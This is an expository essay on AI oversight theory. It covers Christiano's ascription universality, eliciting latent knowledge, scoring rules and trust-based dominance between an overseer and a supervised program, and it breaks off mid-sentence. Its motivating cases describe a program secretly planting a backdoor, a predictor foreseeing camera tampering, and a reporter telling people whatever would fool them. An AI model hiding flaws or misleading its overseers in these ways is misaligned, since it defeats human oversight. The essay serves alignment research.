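# Trusting one program's reports over another's: justified belief, true belief and what a program knows

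## What does it mean to compare what two programs know?

Some proposals for supervising artificial intelligence rely on one program to judge the work of another. A person who cannot check a complicated piece of engineering may ask a trusted question-answering program whether it is safe. That helps only if the trusted program knows everything known by the program it is judging. Suppose a program designs a computer and leaves a backdoor in it, a hidden route by which an attacker could take control. If the trusted program does not know about the backdoor, it may well approve the design. Saying when such an arrangement is safe therefore requires defining what it means for one program to know at least as much as another, which is surprisingly hard.

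The *answerer*, A, is the question-answering program whose reports people would like to rely on. The *computation*, C, is the program whose knowledge A has to match. The *evaluator* is the person or idealised reasoner who compares the two.

A can be the more intelligent program and still not know everything the other knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a strong agent, the overseer, that rewards a weaker one for its actions. The rewards guide the weaker agent well if they estimate each action's value with no error that the weaker agent can foresee. A smarter overseer can still make such errors, because the weaker agent may have had thoughts while choosing its action that the overseer never had. For example, a writer who copies a page from an obscure book knows where it came from, but a far better-read critic may not. One remedy the entry considers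 is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, but the overseer then has to understand something of how the agent's mind is built.

In January 2019, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, tried to define the missing property in *Towards formalizing universality*. He had in mind two schemes for supervising advanced AI. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and delegating them to AI assistants, and the combined system is then used to train a better assistant. In debate, two programs argue before a human judge. Both schemes depend on whether enough people, suitably organised, can follow any reasoning that works.

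No single answerer A could know everything that every computation knows, because some larger computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore gives each computation C its own answerer, A[C], from a family whose members grow with the task. In an idealised version, A[C] depends only on the complexity of C. For example, more complex computations might need longer debates. In a practical version, A[C] also receives C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's internal values throughout training.

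He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with a modest slowdown. In the comments, he named one target involving HCH, an idealised hierarchy in which a person answers questions with the help of further copies of the same person. In the version with perfect optimisation, he hopes that a hierarchy with a budget of *kn*, for some constant *k* greater than 1, would know whatever a hierarchy with a budget of *n* knows. Without such a limit, an overseer might be possible in principle but require far too many resources to use.

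Christiano calls a family of answerers *ascription universal* if, for every computation C, A[C] does at least as well as every set of beliefs that one can reasonably ascribe to C. A[C] does at least as well as another set of beliefs if an evaluator who hears about both still expects what A[C] expects. Christiano calls this relation of trust dominance, and he presents the definition of ascription universality as preliminary. Applying it requires first ascribing a set of beliefs to each of the two programs being compared.

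### Belief, expectation and knowledge

Comparing only the data that two programs have received would miss the differences an overseer has to worry about, because programs can draw different conclusions from the same data. For example, two programs may both have the number 113,327 in memory, but only one of them may have worked out that it is prime.

To have a *belief* is to take something to be true, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A *credence* is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so a forecaster may have a credence of 0.7 in rain. An *expectation* is a best estimate of a quantity, the average of its possible values weighted by credence. If the forecaster gives 0.7 to ten millimetres of rain and 0.3 to none, the expectation is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 millimetres. The expectation of a quantity X is usually written 𝔼[X].

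A *conditional expectation*, 𝔼[X | B], is the estimate of X supposing that B is true. Supposing that the air pressure fell overnight, the forecaster might raise the credence in ten millimetres of rain to 0.9, which makes the expected rainfall 9 millimetres. A credence in a statement is also an expectation, of a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Christiano can therefore treat everything a program believes as one infinite table of expectations, with an entry for each quantity.

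A *justified* belief is one held on a good basis, whether or not it is true. If a reliable barometer indicates rain, the belief that it will rain is justified even if the day stays dry. *Knowledge* requires at least that a belief be both true and justified. Someone who sees rain through the window knows that it is raining, but someone who guesses correctly with the curtains closed does not. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a basis good.

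Christiano considered the natural approach of comparing what A knows with what C knows, but abandoned it because, he wrote, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He works only with beliefs and relies on the evaluator's trust to separate the good ones from the bad. This raises the question of how to find out what a program believes.

### Reading beliefs off a program

Christiano determines what A believes in the most direct way, by asking it. He fixes a language, such as English with arbitrarily long compound terms, and takes A's answers at face value. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and A answers "probably", then A believes that there probably are. This method would miss the beliefs of a program that speaks only Spanish or answers dishonestly, but that hardly matters for A, since people who rely on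 A can use only its answers. Some questions may be impossible to express in the chosen language, even though the beliefs that would answer them have consequences that the language can express. An evaluator can sometimes infer such a belief from A's other answers.

C may be hiding something, or it may be unable to answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the AI research group EleutherAI, notes that the most common way to investigate what a model has encoded is some variant of asking it, and that there is no surefire way to understand the beliefs of trained systems.

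Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show how asking can go wrong. They imagine a vault in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show next. Suppose one plan leads to someone tampering with the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts reassuring footage of a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor then seems to know about the tampering, because it could not have forecast the false footage without some trace of the tampering in its computation.

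Engineers could add a second component, a reporter, and train it to answer questions from the predictor's internal computation, using scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two different reporters would get all of those scenes right. One translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The other works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled into thinking so. Because both give the same answers in training, the engineers cannot tell from those answers which reporter they have. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

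Christiano's 2019 definition therefore allows other ways of ascribing beliefs to C. One is to assume that C has a goal and ask which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible. For example, when a chess program makes a move, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe for the move to be good. It may believe that Black wins a certain line of play, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn).

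Another way is to ask which fact the output depends on. Suppose a program that outputs 1 for prime numbers and 0 for composite ones outputs 1 for 113,327. If the number had been composite, the output would have been 0, so one can say that the program knows the number is prime. If the output would probably, but not certainly, have been 0, the program knows that the number is probably prime. The vault argument has the same form, because the forecast would have been different if nobody had tampered with the camera.

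The method has a particular problem in the arithmetical case, however, because 113,327 is prime and could not have been composite. Saying what the program would have done "if it had been composite" means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood. Logicians call this a logical counterfactual, and Christiano was not sure that anyone could make such reasoning precise.

An observer can also ascribe beliefs to C under particular conditions, or to part of C. If a bilingual system answers differently in Spanish and in English, an observer may ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. If a component arranges data in memory to speed up later use, an observer may ascribe beliefs about that use to the component, even when nothing else in the program represents those beliefs.

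Christiano uses these hypothetical procedures to define what an ascription universal answerer has to match. None of them is a practical method for inspecting software.

### Why every reasonable ascription counts

These procedures can give different results for the same program, and Christiano does not choose between them. He thinks different procedures would ascribe different beliefs even to one person, and he does not claim there is a single answer to what that person really believes. A[C] has to do at least as well as the beliefs any reasonable procedure yields.

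The chess program shows how permissive this is. An observer who assumes that the program is trying to win can infer beliefs about chess from its moves, while one who assumes that it is trying to pass for a human player can infer beliefs about what humans do. The second reading may be far-fetched, but Christiano includes it because leaving a reading out risks missing something that C has worked out. Including a foolish one does little harm, because he expects foolish beliefs to be easier to match.

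The generosity of Christiano's definition also removes a problem in building a reporter. *Two challenges for ELK* points out that an AI may contain many representations that it does not itself believe. An AI that guards a diamond may keep track of what a thief thinks is happening, or it may consist of several sub-agents with their own opinions, some of them usually right. A reporter that mistakes the simulated thief's opinions for the AI's own will mislead people. Under Christiano's definition, nobody has to decide which opinions are the AI's, because A[C] has to match all of them, including the simulated thief's. This makes the definition more secure, but it doesn't help an engineer find the right representation in a real network.

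The demand would become absurd without some limit on which beliefs can be ascribed to a program. Suppose a program only counts upward from 1, and an interpreter compiles a codebook that matches each number to a different theorem, proving each theorem before adding it. By this codebook the program "believes" a great deal of true mathematics, and an answerer slightly more powerful than the counter could not match it, even though all of the mathematics came from the interpreter. Christiano rules out such cases with an informal condition that the ascription itself must not be doing the "hard work". The chess example meets this condition because the interpreter supplies the rules of the game and a guess about the program's aim, while any skill in the resulting beliefs comes from the program.

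*Two challenges for ELK* illustrates the same contrast with reading. A careful reader of a novel infers things the text implies but never states. A student writing a book report after skipping some chapters infers what must have happened in them from general knowledge of how stories go. People can usually tell these two kinds of inference apart, but nobody has a comparable test for a representational system that no one understands, so the hard-work condition is clear at the extremes and vague in between.

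### Can behaviour reveal beliefs at all?

A commenter on Christiano's post made the more basic objection that inferring an agent's beliefs from its outputs is as hopeless as inferring its preferences from them, unless one first assumes something about how rational the agent is. The interpreter would then be prescribing beliefs to the agent instead of discovering them. On this view, the Spanish speaker and the dishonest answerer are two examples of a difficulty that affects every agent that isn't perfectly rational.

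The result about preferences comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent an agent as a reward function R, which records what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour with whatever skill and bias the agent has. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the agent's behaviour, or policy π, so *p*(R) = π. They prove that an observer who knows π perfectly still cannot recover R from π alone, because every reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

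Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude such a planner, even though it looks contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Consider a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. This pair explains the behaviour perfectly and is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it gives no useful information about what the agent wants.

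Every sensible pair of a planner *p* and a reward R also has a mirror image of nearly the same complexity, in which the agent has the opposite desires and is systematically bad at satisfying them. Define the planner −*p* by −*p*(R) = *p*(−R). Then −*p* applied to −R gives *p*(R), the same policy as before. The argument measures complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. To work out which pair is right, the observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

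Their theorems concern rewards, so extending them to beliefs is an analogy, but part of it is easy to draw. For any set of beliefs, some decision rule that ignores beliefs will reproduce the observed behaviour. Reversing both the beliefs and the goals can also leave the behaviour unchanged. For example, a chess program that leaves its queen where the opponent can take it may want to win and believe that the queen is safe, or it may want to lose and see the danger. Showing that the sensible ascriptions of belief are also more complex than the degenerate ones would need a separate argument.

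The objection defeats any attempt to work out from behaviour alone the one set of beliefs that C really has. Christiano instead wants A[C] to match every reasonable interpretation of C. If one interpreter assumes that the chess program wants to win, another assumes that it wants to lose, and both readings are reasonable, A[C] has to match both. This still relies on assumptions about rationality, because observing C can't settle which interpretations are reasonable. The objection has less force against ascriptions based on which fact an output depends on, since they need no assumption about goals. For example, a program that outputs 0 for primes and 1 for composites carries the same information as one that does the reverse.

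### Does an adding program have beliefs?

Another commenter asked about programs too simple for people to describe as having minds. Can a program that only adds two numbers be said to believe anything about how addition works? Does a program that converts images from one format to another believe that the second format is better?

Christiano replied that he assumes no fact of the matter about what a system believes. He would even let an interpreter credit the adding program with arbitrary fixed beliefs about the rules of addition or about which operations will please God. These added beliefs do not make the program harder to match. On his account, C is hard to match only because it can do real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

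The reply is convincing for the adding program. An evaluator who hears that the program "believes" something about God's pleasure has no reason to change any estimate, because nothing in the addition bears on the subject. The evaluator does have good reason to accept the program's answer of 58,301 for 48,713 + 9,588, and A has to do the sum or get the answer some other way. But the reply depends on the hard-work condition. If an interpreter is allowed to prove theorems and then credit them to the adding program, the ascribed beliefs are no longer arbitrary or easy to match.

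### What stays undefined

Christiano says the largest source of informality in his definition is the notion of a reasonable ascription. He gives examples of reasonable procedures but no general rule. In one of his cases, C simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it, Alice and Bob. The simulation determines a great deal about Alice and Bob but represents only atoms. To read off a belief about Alice's mood, an interpreter must first work out which arrangements of atoms amount to a mood. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure does this, and he admits that the vagueness of "reasonable" is a problem in this case.

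What to count as part of C is also a choice. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, imagines replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that stores the same outputs. The table does no reasoning, so an interpreter who looks only at its inner workings finds no hidden beliefs, although its outputs are as dangerous as before. Hubinger worries that training might produce something similar, with the dangerous reasoning in the training process and only its results in the finished program. Christiano answered that the table itself is easy to match, and that the worrying computation is the process that produced it. That answer keeps the definition intact, but an overseer may then have to understand a program's whole training as well as the program.

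Hubinger also describes ascription universality differently, as a property of one system whose explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs one could ascribe to it. A question posted in October 2019, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, applies this definition to a streetlight that switches on in the dark. When lit, the streetlight "believes" that it is dark, and ascribing other beliefs to it adds no information, so it meets the definition even though it would be useless as an overseer. Hubinger's version measures how openly a system reports the information it has, whereas Christiano's measures whether A has enough information to match C. Christiano nevertheless thought Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run.

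Knowledge also remains undefined. Christiano and colleagues counted it as an advantage of their 2021 research programme that it could proceed without settling philosophical questions about knowledge. That seems fair for the camera in the vault, since everyone understands what it means for a camera to show something false. The general comparison between what two programs know has no similarly clear meaning. In a comment on a later post, *Mundane solutions to exotic problems*, Christiano still expected to return to the subject "with a clearer sense of what epistemic competitiveness means", that is, what it takes for an overseer to be able to use whatever information the system it supervises uses.

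## Why not simply require truer beliefs?

The most direct test of whether A knows at least as much as C is whether, on every question, A's belief is at least as close to the truth as C's. This test needs no evaluator and no theory of what makes a belief justified. Christiano considers it in *Towards formalizing universality* and rejects it because no program could pass. Even a program that has all of C's information plus one more true fact will almost certainly be further from the truth than C on some questions.

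### How a true fact can make a belief less accurate

Suppose someone rolls a fair die and hides the result. C knows only that the die is fair. A knows this and whether the number is odd or even. The roll is 3, and the question is whether the number is one of 3, 4 and 6.

C has a credence of 1/2, because three of the six faces would make the answer yes. A knows that the number is 1, 3 or 5, and only one of those would, so A has a credence of 1/3. The answer is yes, so A, the better-informed program, is further from the truth. A common measure of this distance is the squared error, the square of the gap between the credence and the truth, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. C's squared error is (1 − 1/2)² = 0.25 and A's is (1 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.44.

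A has reasoned correctly and was unlucky in this roll. The other rolls show the benefit of its extra information:

| Roll | 3, 4 or 6? | C's credence | A's credence | C's squared error | A's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | no | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | yes | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 5 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
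| 6 | yes | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | | 0.25 | 0.22 |

A does better on average, but worse on two of the six rolls.

Other questions about the die give the same kind of result. There are 64 possible sets of faces, counting the empty set and the full one, so there are 64 questions of the form "is the number in this set?" Whatever the roll, A is closer to the truth than C on 32 of them, equally close on 20 and further away on 12.

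To find a question on which the extra information makes A less accurate than C, let E be the fact that A learns, and consider the claim "either the actual outcome occurred or E is false". The claim is true because the actual outcome did occur. C also gives the claim some credence because E might be false, a possibility that A has ruled out. If C gives the actual outcome a credence of *p* and E a credence of *e*, then C's credence in the claim is *p* + (1 − *e*), whereas A's is *p*/*e*. C's credence is higher by (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*/*e*), which is positive unless C was already certain of E or E leaves only one possible outcome. For the die, the claim is "the number is 3 or it is even", to which C gives 2/3 and A only 1/3. A program that learns something true without learning everything therefore becomes less accurate about some question.

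### Lucky guesses

The test also fails when C is lucky. Suppose 1,048,576 programs each confidently predict a different sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin. Together they cover all 2²⁰ possible sequences, so exactly one program will be right about every toss. A sensible answerer gives heads a credence of 1/2 each time, so it is less accurate than the lucky program on all twenty tosses. To be at least as accurate as every C, A would have to foresee the tosses.

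Christiano accepts that such cases will occur. In a comment on his post, he wrote that C will sometimes trick A because C gets "epistemically lucky" and makes an assumption that A regards as silly but that turns out to be right. Nobody can design an answerer that avoids this, because nothing available beforehand distinguishes the lucky assumption from the silly ones that turn out wrong.

An answerer A can easily pass the test by copying whatever C believes, which would make it exactly as accurate as C on every question. But A would also repeat the false predictions of the other 1,048,575 programs with complete confidence, and if C wrongly believed that its own design was safe, A would agree. An answerer that is useless as an overseer can therefore pass the test, while one that reasons well fails it.

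### Averaging over many questions

A weaker test would require only that A be more accurate on average. This works well for the die, where A's average squared error over all 64 questions is about 0.17 and C's is about 0.21, whatever the roll. But if an examiner asked only the 12 questions on which A does worse, C would have the lower average error.

Someone therefore has to choose which questions to include and how much each one counts. A die has a natural complete list of questions, but people can ask endless questions in English. Equal positive weights over an endless list can't add up to 1, so any average must give some questions more weight than others.

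An average also allows strength in one subject to make up for ignorance in another. Suppose a test has 99 questions about chemistry and one about whether a computer design contains a backdoor, and the design does contain one. A gives a credence of 0.9 to the right answer on each chemistry question, but only 0.1 to the backdoor. C knows no chemistry and gives 0.5 to each answer, but it is certain of the backdoor because C put it there. A's average squared error is 0.018 and C's is about 0.25, so A scores much better even though it doesn't know about the backdoor, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

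Giving the backdoor question more weight would fix this example, but only for someone who already suspected a backdoor. An overseer cannot list in advance everything that C might have detected. The weights also depend on the standpoint of whoever chooses them, though on their interests rather than their beliefs. A chemist and a security engineer could agree on every fact and still weight the questions differently.

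### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Averages also depend on how one measures the error on each question. The obvious measure, the distance between the credence and the truth, gives absurd results. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) describes an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball, from which someone draws a ball at random. Whichever ball comes out, a person who gives each colour a credence of 1/3 has a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a person who gives each colour a credence of 0 has a total error of only 1, despite being certain that no ball will be drawn.

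Weather forecasters had met a related problem decades earlier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters could be tempted to "play the system" by giving the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. He proposed scoring forecasts by their squared errors, added up over the possible outcomes and averaged over the occasions. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. In his example, rain fell on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

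For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is often just the squared error used for the die. It is an example of a *proper scoring rule*, a measure of accuracy on which believers expect to score best by reporting their real credences. If no other report would do as well, the rule is *strictly* proper. Suppose a believer has a credence of *q* and reports *r*. The expected squared error is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

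The choice of *r* does not affect the last term, and the first term is smallest when *r* = *q*, so the believer does best by reporting honestly.

Requiring a proper measure rules out the plain distance but leaves many others. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), there is roughly one proper scoring rule for every strictly convex function, that is, every curve that bends upwards throughout. A familiar alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, −log *p*, where *p* is the credence given to what actually happened. Suppose one program answers a thousand questions with complete certainty and is wrong once, while another always gives a credence of 0.9 to the right answer. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.001 against 0.01, but its logarithmic score is infinitely bad because it gave a credence of 0 to something true. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper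 scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite amount of data.

According to *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, all the rules agree when the forecasters use correct models without estimation error and one has all the information the other has. This is of little help in comparing A with C, because the comparison is meant to show whether A has all of C's information, and real programs often draw imperfect conclusions from the information they have.

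Levinstein suggests choosing a scoring rule by the decisions one expects to face. Someone who thinks rain fairly unlikely may leave the umbrella at home, and an inaccurate credence causes a loss when it leads to the wrong choice. Levinstein uses a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish to show that averaging these losses over the decisions a person might face produces a proper scoring rule. The Brier score gives equal weight to every credence at which a decision might change, whereas the logarithmic score gives more weight to those close to 0 and 1. An engineer might reject a design if the chance of a backdoor were above 1%. Whether a program gives the backdoor a credence of 0.5% or 2% could then determine whether the engineer rejects the design, but if there is a backdoor, the squared errors are close, at 0.99 and 0.96. Choosing a suitable rule therefore requires knowing what the engineer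 has at stake.

Even with a fixed set of questions, a proper score can get worse when a program learns something true. Suppose a theft has three suspects, and C gives the real thief a credence of 0.1 and the second and third suspects 0.5 and 0.4. A has the same information but also learns that the third suspect has an alibi, so its credences become 1/6, 5/6 and 0. The total squared error rises from 1.22 for C to 1.39 for A, because A is much too confident that the second suspect did it. The logarithmic score improves, because A gives the real thief a higher credence.

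Philosophers disagree about how much such cases matter. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) regard them as a reason to doubt the Brier score, and not just a minor clash with intuition. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, replies to Fallis and Lewis's earlier version of the argument and calls their conclusions "somewhat hasty". The cases show at least that when programs are compared on a fixed set of questions, the one with more information does not always get the lower score.

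### Averaging over what might have happened

The better-informed program does have an advantage when scores are averaged over all possible outcomes. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove this for strictly proper scoring rules. If two forecasters both draw the right conclusions from their information, and one has all the other's information and more, the better-informed one never has a worse expected score. Their expected scores are equal only if the extra information never changes the forecast. This is why A's average of 0.22 for the die is better than C's 0.25, although A scores worse on two rolls.

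The average requires a probability for each possible outcome, which for the die was 1/6 per face. Suppose instead that someone has secretly loaded the die so that it lands on 2 or 3 more than 5/12 of the time. A's average squared error on the question about 3, 4 and 6 is then above 0.25, and C does better despite knowing less. A and C both believe that the die is fair, so neither expects this, though a person who knows about the loading does. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states the corresponding assumption explicitly, saying that more information leads to a better expected score when all agents have a common prior, meaning that they start from the same credences.

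One could avoid relying on anybody's credences by using physical chances instead. That is reasonable for dice and perhaps for the weather, but it does not help with whether 113,327 is prime or whether a finished design contains a backdoor. Those answers are already fixed, so the only chances are 0 and 1, and averaging accuracy over those chances just gives accuracy in the actual case, which can be due to luck. Any probability of primality between 0 and 1 has to be the credence of someone who has not yet worked out the answer.

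The choice of probabilities therefore brings back an evaluator in a stronger sense than the choice of questions or scoring rule, because it depends on what somebody believes rather than on what they care about. When an evaluator's beliefs supply the probabilities, expected accuracy comes very close to trust. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) proves a theorem linking the two.

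### Using past results

We can score A's and C's past answers against the facts that later emerged and see which program did better. This seems to avoid this difficulty, because it assumes no probabilities. But Schervish (1989) warns, in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, that a method suited to finding out who has forecast better in the past may not suit deciding who will forecast better in the future.

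The lucky program in the coin example has a perfect record over twenty tosses, but nobody should expect it to predict the next one. Short records can mislead even when nobody has searched through a million programs. If A and C answer the question about 3, 4 and 6 for ten rolls of a fair die, C will have the better average about 20% of the time, compared with about 4% for a hundred rolls.

A long record reduces the role of luck, but it supports a prediction only if the new questions are similar enough to the old ones. For example, a program that has found every flaw in small circuits may miss a flaw that only large circuits can have. Whether the difference in size matters is a separate factual question, and two evaluators with the same record may answer it differently.

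The choice of what to measure from the record also matters. A popular check is *calibration*, meaning that events to which a forecaster gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. In the long run, A and C are both perfectly calibrated about the die. The answer is yes on half of all rolls, as C expects, and on one third of odd rolls and two thirds of even ones, as A expects. Brier similarly noted that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful weather forecasts are. His score does separate A from C, because it also improves when correct forecasts move closer to 0 or 1.

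### Where accuracy is good enough

Average accuracy is still a useful test when people agree on the questions and the scoring rule in advance and can check the answers afterwards. They can then compare two programs without knowing how either works or having a theory of justified belief, and luck matters less as the number of questions grows. Weather services have compared forecasts this way for decades. Waghmare and Ziegel mention public forecasting tournaments that do the same, with Good Judgement Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

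However, a person who relies on A to judge an engineering design that nobody else can check may learn that it has a backdoor only when an attacker uses it. Whether the design has a backdoor may not even have been on anyone's list of questions. Knowing that A is usually more accurate than C would still be valuable, but it would not show whether C knows something about this design that A does not.

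## What does it mean for an evaluator to trust one program over another?

Christiano proposes dominance as an alternative to comparing beliefs with the facts. Program A dominates program B if an evaluator who hears what both programs believe still expects what A expects.

Let 𝔼 be the evaluator's expectation, 𝔼₁ that of A and 𝔼₂ that of C. In *Towards formalizing universality*, A dominates C if

𝔼[X | F(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | F(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

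for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property F.

X is the quantity in question, such as tomorrow's rainfall, or a variable that equals 1 if a computer design has a backdoor and 0 otherwise. *Bounded* means that X stays between two fixed limits, so it has a finite expectation. F is information about the two programs' beliefs, such as "A gives the backdoor a credence of about 1% and C about 99%". The left side is the evaluator's estimate of X after learning F. The right side is the evaluator's estimate, also after learning F, of the number A would give for X. It contains two expectations because the evaluator may not know A's exact number.

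If F includes A's estimate of X, the evaluator has to adopt that estimate, even if F also includes a different one from C. In the backdoor example, an evaluator who hears 1% from A and 99% from C must settle on about 1%. Someone who suspects that C can plant a backdoor without A noticing would not settle on 1%, because they would expect exactly those reports if C had done so. For that person, A does not dominate C. The evaluator can decide this before hearing any reports, by checking whether A's estimate should be believed in every possible pair of reports.

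### Why the evaluator needs to hear about both programs

If F conveys no information, the condition becomes 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X]], which means only that the evaluator does not expect A's estimate to be too high or too low on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this is not enough for trust. A reasoner gives a statement a credence of 1/2. It expects its future self to work out whether the statement is true, then adopt a credence of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The reasoner's expectation of its future credence is 1/2, the same as its present credence, yet it should not trust its future self. The condition fails once F includes the future credence, because a reasoner who learns that this will be 1 concludes that the statement is false.

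F must also be able to cover beliefs about other questions. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and A sees the first while C sees the second. Asked whether the coins match, both programs give a credence of 1/2, and an evaluator who hears only those two answers has no reason to disagree. But if the evaluator also learns that A believes the first coin is heads and C believes the second is heads, it can tell that they match. C knew something that A did not, but the evaluator could not have learned this from their answers to the original question. Christiano therefore lets F draw on everything in the two programs' tables of expectations.

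### Screening off

To see how the condition works, suppose someone rolls a fair die and hides the result from the evaluator. The question is again whether the number is 3, 4 or 6. This time A knows only whether the number is odd or even, and C knows only whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). The evaluator knows which kind of fact each program has.

| Roll | A's credence | C's credence | Evaluator's credence after hearing both |
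|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

An evaluator who hears only A's report will adopt it, since the answer is yes for one of the three odd numbers and two of the three even ones. But if C reports too and both programs report 1/3, the number is odd and low, so it is 1 or 3, and the evaluator's credence is 1/2. The evaluator has combined two facts that no single program had. So neither program dominates the other.

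Now suppose A knows both facts. It gives a credence of 1/2 if the number is 1 or 3, 0 if it is 2 or 5, and 1 if it is 4 or 6. Once the evaluator has heard A's report, C's report changes nothing. A is then said to *screen off* C.

The evaluator and A also agree when the evaluator learns only part of what the programs believe. If the evaluator hears C's report of 1/3 and nothing from A, the number is 1, 2 or 3, and the evaluator's credence is 1/3. A's credence would be 1/2, 0 and 1/2 for these numbers, so the evaluator expects it to be (1/2 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3. The two sides of the formula match because A has already taken into account anything F could reveal.

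The trust condition also gives sensible results in the cases where the truth test failed. In the earlier die example, C knew only that the die was fair, so it would have said 1/2 whatever the roll. An evaluator who hears A's 1/3 and C's 1/2 will therefore say 1/3. Similarly, an evaluator with a credence of 1/2 in heads has no reason to change it after hearing the predictions of the program that happens to be right about twenty coin tosses.

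Dominance is stronger than screening off because it also requires that the evaluator can adopt A's estimates unchanged. Suppose A knows both facts about the die but always reports half its real credence. An evaluator who knows this can double A's report and has no use for C's, so A still screens off C. But A does not dominate C, because the evaluator doesn't adopt the number A reports.

A commenter on Christiano's post proposed dropping this extra demand, because it can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with C. If the evaluator has just thought of a random number, A cannot be expected to know it, and the evaluator will not accept A's estimate. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once the evaluator knows A's estimate of X, further information about the programs does not change the evaluator's own:

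𝔼[X | 𝔼₁[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼₁[X], F(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)].

Christiano replied that A would still have to know what the evaluator knows. His counterexample is easier to follow with two envelopes, each containing a 0 or a 1. Only one envelope counts, and X is the number in it. A and C know both numbers but not which envelope counts. The evaluator knows that the left one counts but not what is in it.

If the envelopes contain different numbers, A's estimate of X is 1/2. An evaluator who hears only this also estimates 1/2. But if the evaluator then hears that C believes the left envelope contains a 1, the estimate rises to 1. C's belief changes the evaluator's estimate even though A knew everything that C did. The commenter's formula therefore fails here too, because the evaluator can combine what the programs know with a fact that A lacks.

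### When the question is about A's own answer

Christiano allows only "nice" properties F because some quantities depend on what A believes. For example, let X equal 1 if A's estimate of X is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A's estimate of X is then its credence in the statement "A gives this statement a credence below 1/2". Gödel's diagonal lemma, from mathematical logic, lets one construct such self-referential statements in a formal language that can describe programs.

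X is 1 if A reports 0.4, and 0 if A reports 0.5 or 0.7. The evaluator can work out X from any exact number A reports, and X never equals that number. So if F could state A's estimates exactly, no program would dominate any other, however well it reasoned. The evaluator does better than A only because it sees A's answer once that answer is fixed.

Christiano therefore wants F to be simple to define and *open* in the product topology. A property is open if, whenever the programs' tables have it, one can confirm this by checking finitely many entries to finite precision. For example, "A's estimate is between 0.49 and 0.51" is open, but "A's estimate is exactly 0.5" is not, because no finite number of decimal places can rule out a slightly different value.

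But openness alone does not solve the problem. "A's estimate is below 1/2" is also an open property, because any number below 1/2 is below it by some margin. An evaluator who learns that A's estimate is below 1/2 knows that X is 1, but expects A's estimate to be below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the same problem for a reasoner that learns its future credence will be above some threshold.

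Their solution is to blur the threshold, and Christiano likewise mentions continuity as the least that could plausibly avoid the paradox. A piece of information is continuous if it changes only gradually as the beliefs it describes change. A yes-or-no property of a number that can take any value in a range cannot do this, because it has to switch from no to yes somewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a short interval. The same idea turns the dominance condition into

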